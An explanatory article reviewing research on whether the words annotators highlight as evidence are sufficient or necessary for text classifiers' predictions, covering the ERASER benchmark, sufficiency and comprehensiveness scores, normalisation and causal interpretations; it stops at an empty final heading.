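# Are the Text Spans People Mark as Evidence Sufficient or Necessary for a Model's Prediction?

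## Highlighted evidence and what it was assumed to show

People who label texts for machine learning sometimes also mark the words that justify each label. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) asked 40 undergraduates to highlight whatever they considered a personal attack in comments from English Wikipedia. About four students read each comment, and a word counted as marked if most of them had marked it. In the comment "Get a job, you hippie s***bag", which was labeled a personal attack, the majority marked the whole sentence, although the researchers point out that the last two words, or even the last one, might have been enough.

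The marked words are called a human highlight, or a human rationale in research papers, and the rest of the text is the complement. The highlight is sufficient if a model trained to label such comments still predicts "personal attack" from the highlight alone, and necessary if the model no longer predicts it from the complement alone. A 2019 benchmark included sufficiency in its definition of a highlight. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran both tests on human highlights from six datasets and found that the highlights often did not pass.

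A text classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, say 0.97 for "personal attack" and 0.03 for "no attack", and predicts the label with the highest probability. The probabilities also matter, because a model can keep the same prediction while becoming much less confident. The dataset stores each highlight as a mask, with a 1 for each highlighted word and a 0 for every other word. For the six-word comment, the majority's mask is 1 1 1 1 1 1, and the narrowest defensible mask is 0 0 0 0 0 1. Swapping the ones and zeros gives the mask of the complement.

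Carton, Rathore and Tan mask a text by deleting every word marked zero. Under the narrow mask, the model receives a single word of abuse. Under the majority's mask, the highlight is the full comment and the complement is empty. The two tests compare the model's probability for its original prediction before and after the deletion. Sufficiency is high when that probability changes little with the highlight alone, and comprehensiveness is high when it falls sharply with the complement alone.

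### Why researchers collected highlights

Highlighted evidence was first used for training. A model given a long film review and the label "positive" needs many examples to learn which of the several hundred words support the label. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that annotators highlight the evidence, since they were already reading the text. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of between eight and nine highlights per review.

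Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. For each highlight in a training review they made a contrast copy with that one passage deleted, and they required the machine to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a review $x$ with label $y$ (+1 or −1), a contrast copy $v$ and the weights $w$, the condition is

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \geq \mu,$$

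where $\mu$ is the required margin; the method tolerates some violations at a price. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy went from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removes about a third of the errors. Highlights on only half of the reviews already gave 91.7 percent. The extra labour was moderate: for three of four annotators, labelling with highlights took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

The same experiments included early versions of the later tests. A model trained on reviews with the highlights cut out did clearly worse than one trained on full reviews, which Zaidan and colleagues took as a sign that the highlights often covered most of the usable evidence. A model trained on the highlights alone did worse still, and they concluded that one "cannot hope to do well simply by training on just the rationales". Both experiments changed the training data, so they provide little evidence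 about how an already trained model uses a highlight. But they gave an early reason not to treat highlights as a full substitute for the text. Zaidan and colleagues also didn't assume that annotators mark everything. They expected limited patience, sloppiness and bias, and Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to mark in *Modeling Annotators*.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to do the highlighting itself. One network, the generator, selects words from the text, and another, the encoder, makes the prediction from only those words. The two learn together from the labels, without any human highlights. The training loss adds up the prediction error, a penalty for every selected word, and a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered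 words. For example, if the model gives a beer five stars for its appearance, it should also select a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The paper used human annotations only for evaluation. In about a thousand reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect of the beer, and 96 percent of the words that the best generator selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance. A comparison model with attention, which learns a weight for each word, reached 81 percent.

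This work changed the meaning of "rationale". For Zaidan and colleagues, a rationale was evidence a person had noticed. Lei and colleagues required that "the selected words must alone suffice for prediction", and *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) likewise defined a rationale as a "short yet sufficient" part of the text. The requirement is reasonable in such a system, because the encoder sees only the selected words and training pushes them to be sufficient. When a student marks words in a comment and a model is later trained on full comments, nothing similar pushes the marked words to be sufficient for that model's prediction.

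Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) addressed a drawback of short selections. If one insult is enough for the label, a model trained to find the shortest sufficient selection is not rewarded for including a second. A moderator would then see only part of the evidence, and the person who wrote the comment might conclude that the rest of it was fine. The researchers therefore added an adversarial predictor that reads the unselected text, and trained the selecting network to leave nothing there that would help it predict the label. They evaluated the selections against highlights made by their students.

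### ERASER and its assumption

By 2019 several groups had methods for picking out the words behind a prediction, but each tested its own on different data with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into one format so that the methods could be compared on equal terms. The benchmark scores each method on the overlap between its chosen words and the words people marked, and on the chosen words' effect on the model, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

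When DeYoung and colleagues introduced the human highlights, they wrote that "by definition, rationales should be *sufficient* to make predictions", though they might not be comprehensive. To address this, they paid people to go through part of the texts in some of the datasets again and mark all the evidence. In 50 film reviews marked this way, highlights cover 19.1 percent of the text, compared with 7.5 percent in the ordinary validation reviews.

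DeYoung and colleagues did not check sufficiency this way. They reported the benchmark's sufficiency scores for words picked by explanation methods, but not for the human highlights. They also did not specify whether a person or a trained model was supposed to make the predictions. If a person makes them, the claim that the highlights are sufficient is close to a truism, since someone who marks the words that justify a label presumably marks words from which others can see the label. If a trained model makes them, the claim is empirical and could easily be false. Carton, Rathore and Tan wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier work that had systematically examined human highlights with these measures.

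### Convincing people and describing a model

ERASER's two kinds of score correspond to plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish strictly in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not describe the reasoning of the model whose decision they accompany.

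Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it when they shouldn't. Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would soon learn to distrust predictions marked with punctuation, but the marks would not show how the model decides.

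They concluded from this that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation fits the model, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels should not be used either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

In ERASER's results, the method that better matched human highlights did not always find the words that most affected the model's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On the film reviews, attention matched the human highlights better (0.42 against 0.28, on a measure of how highly a method ranks the words people marked), but removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.19 on average, against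 0.13 for attention). On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME did better on both measures.

A human highlight is plausible almost by definition, since a person chose it to justify a label, but it doesn't describe any model's reasoning. When a model fails to reach the label from a highlight, the annotator has not necessarily made a mistake. The model may rely on other words, or it may handle fragments badly. Overlap with human highlights therefore measures plausibility, and it indicates faithfulness only to the extent that the model uses the same evidence as people.

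In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still uses the terms plausibility and faithfulness, and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach their goal. She also describes how research has moved from highlights towards free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer.

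### The six datasets

Carton, Rathore and Tan took four datasets from ERASER and added two, and these six recur in the later work. The lengths and shares below are their averages.

| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Share highlighted | What people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19% | Every passage they considered an attack, and nothing if they saw none |
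| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is a snippet of a film review positive or negative? | 19 | 35% | Nothing: an algorithm derived the highlights |
| Movie Reviews | Is a full film review positive or negative? | 774 | 11% | The most important words that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it, without hunting for all of them |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 322 | 23% | The two to four sentences needed for the answer |
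| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia extract support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24% | One continuous passage that supports or refutes the claim |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 21 | 25% | Words that explain the label, under different rules for each label |

DeYoung and colleagues split and count the texts differently, so their shares are not identical (about 9 percent for the Movie Reviews training set and 20 percent for FEVER). They treat FEVER's highlights as more or less complete by default, while Carton, Rathore and Tan expect them to miss relevant material because a single passage may not contain all of it.

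The WikiAttack labels come from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), in which crowd workers judged more than 100,000 comments. The students' highlights cover only about a thousand of these. On average, 19 percent of a comment is highlighted, but the share is about 35 percent for attacking comments and under 5 percent for harmless ones, where the correct choice is to highlight nothing.

In their guidelines for Movie Reviews, Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators for enough highlights to provide "convincing support" for the label. They added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything," and said that anyone who went back to a paragraph to look for more was probably working too hard.

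Carton, Rathore and Tan derived the highlights for SST from sentiment scores rather than from evidence marked by annotators. SST represents each snippet as a grammatical tree, with a sentiment score between −2 and 2 for every word, every phrase and the whole snippet. The researchers worked down from the top of the tree and kept a phrase if its score was stronger, in either direction, than that of any part inside it. In "While surprisingly sincere, this average little story is adorned with some awesome action photography", the procedure picks out "surprisingly sincere" and "awesome". They expected the highlights to be complete because the procedure collects everything with strong sentiment, but nobody judged that these words justified the snippet's label.

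The rules for e-SNLI are the most particular. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added explanations to an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premise is an image caption, and the hypothesis is a sentence that a crowd worker wrote to follow from it (entailment), to conflict with it (contradiction) or to do neither (neutral). According to *NILE* (2020), a later paper that uses the data, annotators first highlighted words that could explain the label and then wrote an explanation with them. DeYoung and colleagues give the rules for marking:

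- for entailment, at least one word in the premise;
- for contradiction, at least one word in each sentence;
- for neutral pairs, words in the hypothesis only.

In a contradiction pair where a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis, the highlighted words are those two verbs. Highlights for neutral pairs never include words from the premise, so a model given only the highlight has words from just one of the two sentences it must compare. Highlights cover close to 40 percent of the words in entailment pairs and 16 percent in neutral pairs.

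DeYoung and colleagues report how far annotators agree on what to mark using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.62 for both BoolQ (yes/no questions) and CoS-E (commonsense questions), 0.71 for Movie Reviews, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for FEVER. They had no figure for the seventh dataset, on clinical trials. They call this substantial agreement or better, which is fair, but the figures are not equally well supported. The FEVER figure comes from 24 documents, in which members of the ERASER team compared their own marks with the existing ones. The e-SNLI sample is large (9,807 pairs, three annotators each), but each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own vote, which raises kappa.

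Annotators agreed less on WikiAttack, which is not in ERASER. Carton, Mei and Resnick measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, and got 0.53 for whole comments and 0.41 for single words. They attributed the lower figure partly to students differing over whether to include articles and adverbs.

Annotators differ most in how much they mark. In the 2007 study, one annotator averaged 5 highlights per film review and another averaged 11. About the first annotator's highlights, 91 percent overlapped with another annotator's, while the first annotator had marked 40 percent of the second's.

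## What makes a span sufficient or necessary

Whether a highlight is sufficient or necessary depends on the model and the text. The same marked words may be enough for one classifier to predict the label but not for another. A sufficiency test gives the model only the highlight, and a necessity test gives it only the rest of the text.

In an invented review, "The acting is superb and I left the cinema smiling", an annotator has highlighted only "superb". A classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.70 on "superb" alone, and 0.80 on the complement, "The acting is and I left the cinema smiling". On an empty input it gives 0.50, which is chance level in a two-label task.

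### Two conventions for the same scores

For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues turned both tests into subtractions. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's probability for label $j$, where $j$ is the label it predicts from the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the highlight and $x \setminus r$ the complement. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

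For the review, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the model's confidence, and *low* sufficiency, because the model should be about as confident with the highlight alone as with the full text. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident once the highlight was gone, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the highlight was the reason for the prediction. A negative sufficiency is easier to understand, since a favourable review may include some complaints that the highlight leaves out, making the model more confident with the highlight alone.

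Carton and colleagues changed the formulas so that both scores run from 0 to 1 and a high score is good on both. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's predicted label and $\alpha$ for the mask of the highlight,

$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha)\big),$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x, 1-\alpha)\big).$$

The review now has a sufficiency of 0.80 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10, though the model and the highlight have not changed. A reader who moves between papers can easily read sufficiency backwards, because a score of 0.20 is fairly good in ERASER but poor in Carton and colleagues' version.

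The $\max$ operation discards negative differences. If the model gave 0.95 to "positive" on the highlight alone, ERASER's sufficiency would be −0.05 and the bounded score would be 1. Carton and colleagues accepted this loss to keep the scores within bounds and found that it made little practical difference on their data.

ERASER's published scores for explanation methods also differ because those methods rank words instead of marking a fixed set. DeYoung and colleagues therefore computed the differences for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averaged them. A human highlight has a fixed extent, so it gets one difference per text. Papers then average over all the texts in a dataset, which hides how much the scores vary between texts. An average bounded sufficiency of 0.80 could mean that the model loses some confidence with every highlight, or that it loses none with four highlights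 in five and all of it with the fifth.

### What normalising changes

A comprehensiveness of 0.10 looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. But the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 even with no text, so deleting the entire review would lower its confidence by only 0.40. Carton and colleagues call this gap between the full text and the empty input the null difference, and they use it to rescale both scores. With $\mathbf{0}$ for the mask that keeps nothing and $\mathbf{1}$ for the mask that keeps everything,

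$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(\alpha) - \text{Suff}(\mathbf{0})}{1 - \text{Suff}(\mathbf{0})}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(\alpha)}{\text{Comp}(\mathbf{1})}.$$

For the review, the bounded sufficiency of an empty highlight is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is therefore (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. When none of the differences is negative, the two formulas reduce to something easier to read:

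$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(\text{highlight}) - p(\text{empty})}{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{complement})}{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})}.$$

The model's confidence is 0.40 higher with the full text than with no text. The word "superb" alone provides half of that increase, and deleting the word from the full text removes a quarter of it.

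The correction matters most when a model strongly favours one label by default. For example, the Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." in Carton and colleagues' data has an empty highlight because it contains no attack to mark. The empty highlight still has a high bounded sufficiency of 0.971. The model had learned to answer "no attack" almost regardless of the input, so the null difference is only 0.029. After normalisation, the highlight's sufficiency is 0.

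Normalising can also change how two classifiers compare. Suppose a second classifier gives the same 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80 for the review but only 0.10 for the empty input, because it predicts "negative" by default. Its null difference is 0.80, so its normalised sufficiency is higher, at 0.75, and its normalised comprehensiveness is lower, at about 0.13. The highlight raises the probability by more for this classifier, which starts from a lower value, but so does the rest of the review.

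Dividing by the null difference makes the scores unstable when that difference is small. Carton and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs words separately, had very high normalised scores on the SST film snippets. They traced this to the model's low confidence. Its probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7, so the null difference was small and slight changes in probability had a large effect on the scores. If a model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the full text, the denominator is zero and the normalised scores are undefined.

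### The model's label or the correct one

All the formulas so far are calculated for the label the model predicts, even when that label is wrong. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use ERASER's subtraction but apply it to the probability of the correct label. The result is the same when the model classifies a text correctly, but it can be the reverse when the model makes a mistake.

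Suppose a positive review spends most of its length complaining about the cinema's seats, and the annotator highlights "a superb film". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.30 on the highlight alone. ERASER's sufficiency for the model's own prediction is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. This is a poor score, meaning the highlight doesn't account for that prediction. If sufficiency is computed for the correct label instead, it is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, and the highlight looks more than sufficient.

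Judging whether the highlight describes the model's reasoning requires the model's own prediction, since a faithful explanation has to cover mistakes as well. The correct label is better for testing whether the highlighted words would help a model get the answer right. Kamp and colleagues are interested in this second question, and they suggest reading the score as "contextual impact", the effect of the words outside the highlight. A positive score means those words help, a negative score means they hurt, and a score near zero means they make little difference. In one SST snippet, the score is negative because the model gives "positive" a higher probability from the highlighted words "the greatest family-oriented" than from the whole snippet.

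Sufficiency-accuracy ignores probabilities and measures how often the model predicts the correct label from the highlights alone. In the example about superb acting, the fall from 0.90 to 0.70 leaves the label at "positive", so the highlight counts as sufficient if the review is positive. Carton and colleagues added this measure because a drop in probability could mean either that the model makes more errors or that it assigns lower probability to the same answers. Necessity can also be judged by the label. The model still predicts "positive" from the complement, at 0.80, so by that standard the highlight is not necessary.

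### Redundant and combined evidence

A span that passes one test may fail the other. In "You are an idiot and a liar", suppose the annotator marks only "idiot". A reasonable classifier would label that word alone an attack, so the highlight is sufficient. It would also label the rest of the sentence an attack, because "liar" is still there, so the highlight is not necessary. The two insults are redundant because either supports the label on its own. Carton and colleagues give a real example, a Wikipedia comment whose highlight misses a second personal attack and has a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001.

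Suppose the passage is "Tom arrived on Monday. Maria arrived the day after him", the claim is that Maria arrived on Tuesday, and the annotator marks only the first sentence. With the claim kept in the input, a model that can do the task confirms it from both sentences together but not from either one alone. The highlight is therefore necessary but insufficient, a pattern called dependency. If the model falls back on its empty-input guess whenever a sentence is missing, the highlight has a normalised sufficiency of 0 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, the reverse of the scores for the lone insult.

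Real texts are often less clear-cut. For the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released", Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia extract that introduces the album by name and continues, "It was released on July 1, 1997". The highlight leaves out the album's title, and its sufficiency is 0.005. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.224, so the model kept most of its confidence without the highlight. The missing title explains why the marked words are insufficient on their own, but not why the model did fairly well without them.

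A low comprehensiveness score may mean that the annotator left out a second piece of evidence, or that the model relies on something the annotator would never have marked. A low sufficiency score may mean that half of a combination is missing, or that the model never learned the combination. We can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone. Carton and colleagues later delete highlighted words at random and track both scores, which gives some indication of whether the words duplicate each other or depend on each other.

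*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly finds that, in machine-made explanations, features chosen for sufficiency and features chosen for necessity each describe a model incompletely but complement each other. Its method sets a trade-off between the two criteria, and varying that trade-off revealed important features that either criterion alone would have missed.

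### The marked set, each marked word and all the evidence

"The highlight is necessary" can mean that the model needs the marked words as a group, or that it needs every one of them. People also use it loosely to mean that the annotator found all the evidence. The two invented texts show how these claims differ. In the table, "each part needed" means that deleting that part alone from the full text stops the model from predicting the label.

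| What the annotator marks | Sufficient? | Needed as a group? | Each part needed? | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | yes | no | no | no |
| "idiot" and "liar" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The whole insulting comment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The sentence about Tom | no | yes | yes | no |
| The sentences about Tom and Maria | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Comprehensiveness measures whether the model needs the marked words as a group. The name is confusing because it suggests completeness, and DeYoung and colleagues also call a highlight "comprehensive" when annotators have marked all the supporting evidence. If the annotator has marked all the evidence and the model uses nothing else, the model should do no better on the remaining words than on an empty input. But a high score doesn't prove that the annotator marked all the evidence. The sentence about Tom gets the highest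 possible score with half of the evidence unmarked.

Deleting a group together and deleting its members one by one can give opposite answers about whether it is necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes this explicit by defining a set of factors as necessary for an outcome to the extent that at least one of them is present when the outcome occurs. If every comment that a model labels an attack contains "idiot" or "liar", the pair is fully necessary even though many attacks contain only one of them. Necessity in this sense works like recall, the share of relevant cases that a search finds, and it describes a collection of texts rather than a single text.

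Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) want every selected word to be necessary, a property they call "efficiency". In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, they train a model to select its own evidence. They score each selected word by the probability that the label holds with the word included and fails with it removed, while the other selected words stay. The score for the whole selection is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one word with a probability of zero makes the whole score zero.

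That formula gives a higher score for selecting one of the two insults than for selecting both. If the selection is "idiot" and "liar", either can be removed without changing the label, so the score is 0. If the selection is "idiot" alone, the label depends on it, and the score can reach 1. This makes sense for a short explanation, but it leaves the second insult unmarked, which is the drawback Carton, Mei and Resnick set out to remove.

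Neither ERASER's scores nor the bounded ones penalise long highlights. If the annotator marks the whole review about superb acting, the highlight is the full text and the complement is empty. ERASER's sufficiency is then 0, and only a negative value would be better. Comprehensiveness equals the full null difference of 0.40, and both normalised scores are 1. The students' majority highlight of "Get a job, you hippie s***bag" covers the entire comment, so it passes both tests as long as the model is more confident on the comment than on an empty input, but passing doesn't show which words mattered.

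*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which DeYoung and colleagues followed when they defined their scores, requires a good selection to be sufficient, comprehensive and compact. Compactness limits the number of selected words and the number of switches between selected and unselected words. Without these limits, according to the paper, selecting the full text trivially satisfies the sufficiency condition. Human annotators have no such limits, so a report of the scores for their spans must also give the share of the text they marked.

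### Necessary and sufficient causes

Long before these tests, statisticians and philosophers worked on the same pair of ideas for causes in general. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider an event $x$, such as exposure to a chemical, and an event $y$, such as a disease. With a prime for "did not happen" and a subscript for a condition that someone imposes,

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y').$$

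The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the probability that someone who was healthy and not exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. $PNS$ is the probability that a person would fall ill if exposed and stay healthy if not. Tian and Pearl took these definitions from Pearl's earlier paper of the same main title (1999), in which Pearl argues that necessity and sufficiency are independent aspects of causation and that an explanation of a specific case should use both.

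An epidemiologist can never observe the same patient both with and without the exposure, so in general these probabilities can only be bounded, and even that takes experimental data. But a researcher can run a text classifier on the same review with and without its highlight. If we read the model's probability as the chance that it outputs the label, we can then ask what the subtractions mean in causal terms.

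For the review, that chance is 0.90 with the highlight and 0.80 without it. Tian and Pearl's limits place $PNS$ between the difference, 0.10, and the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.80, which is 0.20. The lower limit equals the bounded comprehensiveness, which also cannot fall below zero. Dividing both limits by 0.90 puts $PN$ between 0.11 and 0.22. The lower limits become exact values if the highlight can only push the model towards "positive", an assumption called monotonicity. Many words violate this assumption because they push towards "positive" in one sentence and away from it in another.

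Sufficiency scores match the causal definition less closely. $PS$ starts from a case without the cause and adds it, so the natural comparison is between an empty input and the highlight alone. Under monotonicity, $PS$ equals (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Normalised sufficiency has the same numerator but divides by 0.90 − 0.50, which gives 0.50, because its ceiling is the model's confidence on the full text rather than certainty. ERASER's plain subtraction includes no case without the highlight, so it has no close causal counterpart.

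Deleting a span may not be the right way to test whether it is necessary. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". For a perfect detector of hate speech, "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is harmless. This judgement of necessity comes from replacing "women" with another word. Deleting it leaves the fragment "I hate", so if the model's output changes, the cause may be the missing meaning or the broken sentence. Using a mask symbol instead doesn't solve this, because a classifier trained on complete sentences has not seen such symbols during that training.

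Balkır and colleagues instead blank out random parts of the sentence and let a language model fill the gaps with natural phrases. A word's necessity is roughly how often the prediction flips when the word is among the replaced parts, and its sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other parts change. They trained the language model only on harmless text because otherwise it might fill the space around "women" with abuse, and the method would attribute to "women" a prediction that the abuse caused. Deleting words gives no similar control over what the remaining words imply.

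The two scores revealed errors that a single importance score missed. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers and measured how sufficient and necessary the word "Muslims" was for their predictions on openly hateful test sentences. For two classifiers trained to detect abuse, SHAP, a common method for scoring a word's importance, gave the word nearly equal values, 0.39 and 0.37, but its sufficiency was 0.82 for the first and 0.41 for the second. The first wrongly flagged 78 percent of neutral or friendly sentences that mention Muslims, compared with 22 percent for the second.

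Replacement has a drawback too, because the result depends on what one puts in. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran such tests on eight recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They tested the factors that the models named as reasons, so the results don't concern human highlights. In one task, a model judged how risky a prompt was. Replacing the passage it had named first with a contrasting one changed its rating in about 71 percent of trials, compared with 31 percent when the new passage had the same risk type. In another task, the models matched clients to financial advisers. Replacing the factor named first changed the match 62 percent of the time, and declaring it unknown changed the match 53 percent of the time, although the order of the top three factors was the same with both methods.

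They also ranked the named factors by necessity and by sufficiency. In the adviser task, the two rankings correlated only weakly, between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model, where 1 means the same order. The fact about a client that most often changed the recommendation when altered was frequently not the one that best preserved it when everything else about the client was unknown.

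## How human highlights score on the two tests

Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on full texts from each of the six datasets. They then deleted the words outside the human highlights to test sufficiency, and the words inside them to test necessity. When a task included a question or a claim, they appended it to the document.

The four classifiers differ in how much of a text they can use. Logistic regression weighs each word separately. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts texts by the words they contain. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. RoBERTa is a language model that had learned general English from a large collection of text before Carton and colleagues trained it further on each dataset. With roughly 117 million parameters, it is very small next to the language models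 of 2026, but in 2020 it was close to the best available for such tasks.

RoBERTa was the most accurate on all six datasets. The LSTM generally came next, then the two simpler models. The LSTM did badly on Movie Reviews, where the texts are long and there are only 2,000 of them to learn from. Logistic regression did little better than guessing on MultiRC.

### The best model had the lower sufficiency

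In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, at between about 0.3 and 0.5, while Carton and colleagues call it "abysmal" for the simpler models.

Much of this comes from how confident the models are to begin with. Take two invented classifiers for a task with two labels, one hesitant and one confident:

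| | Hesitant classifier | Confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the full text | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability on the highlight alone | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Probability on the complement | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Probability on an empty input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 0.63 |

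The hesitant classifier's confidence can fall by only 0.10, so its sufficiency is high and its comprehensiveness is low whatever the annotator marked. Once we divide each classifier's drop in confidence by the largest drop possible for it, the confident classifier scores higher on both tests.

When Carton and colleagues normalised the scores on real data, the weaker models lost their advantage in sufficiency, except for logistic regression on SST, which had a small null difference. They concluded that researchers should be careful when comparing these scores across models. If a new explanation method has higher sufficiency than an older one but the two were tested on different models, the difference may come entirely from the models.

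A single model's scores can change during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing over the next four, most visibly the sufficiency of FEVER highlights. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. Carton and colleagues say that most of these changes were not drastic but could still decide a close comparison between two methods. For logistic regression, they also varied a setting that limits how large the word weights can grow. Both normalised scores rose as accuracy rose, except on MultiRC, where they rose although the model never learned the task. This exception makes it harder to treat a high score as a sign that the model has found the right evidence.

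Comprehensiveness did not follow the annotation instructions either. Carton and colleagues expected highlights to be complete if annotators had to mark everything relevant or if the dataset's construction guaranteed it. For RoBERTa, e-SNLI scored highest, as they expected, but Movie Reviews came second, even though Zaidan and colleagues had told their annotators not to look for every piece of evidence. SST and WikiAttack scored lower, although their highlights should have been complete. MultiRC came fourth, but it is unclear whether that is a surprise, because the paper's overview of the datasets lists MultiRC's highlights as complete and its discussion of the results treats them as incomplete.

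These scores are unnormalised, and normalising them changes the pattern slightly. Comprehensiveness is then generally lower for the three tasks with a single text (WikiAttack, SST and Movie Reviews) than for the three in which the model must relate a text to a question, a claim or a second sentence. This makes sense because a hostile review usually contains redundant evidence, whereas a claim about a release date may depend on one sentence of the extract.

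### Differences between labels

A dataset's average can also hide large differences between labels. For RoBERTa, sufficiency was fairly similar across labels except on e-SNLI, but comprehensiveness varied widely.

The extreme case is WikiAttack, where the nearly empty highlights of harmless comments were more sufficient than those of attacking comments because the model predicts "no attack" by default. After normalisation, the sufficiency of the harmless comments' highlights fell steeply, which matches their low comprehensiveness.

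In FEVER, deleting the highlighted evidence lowered the model's confidence much more when it had answered "refutes" than when it had answered "supports". Carton and colleagues considered two explanations. Refuting evidence might be harder to replace, because many sentences may fit a claim while only one contradicts it, or the model might simply be biased towards "supports". Such a bias could produce the gap by itself. Suppose the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.80 on an empty input. If deletion lowers a "supports" answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the drop is 0.10 out of a possible 0.15. If deletion lowers a "refutes" answer from 0.95 to 0.45, the drop is 0.50 out of a possible 0.75. The second drop is five times as large, but both are two thirds of the maximum.

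When Carton and colleagues normalised the FEVER scores, the two labels scored about the same, which supports model bias as the explanation. Normalising did not remove the gap for Movie Reviews and MultiRC, where deleting the highlight still did more damage to predictions of "negative" and "false" than to predictions of "positive" and "true", although people had marked similar amounts of text for both. The researchers attribute this to an interaction between the meaning of the task and what the model learns, which does little to explain the gap.

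The e-SNLI training data contain the three labels in equal numbers, but RoBERTa still learned a strong bias toward "neutral". Because balanced training data don't guarantee a balanced default answer, the empty-input baseline has to be measured for each model.

### Accuracy with highlights alone

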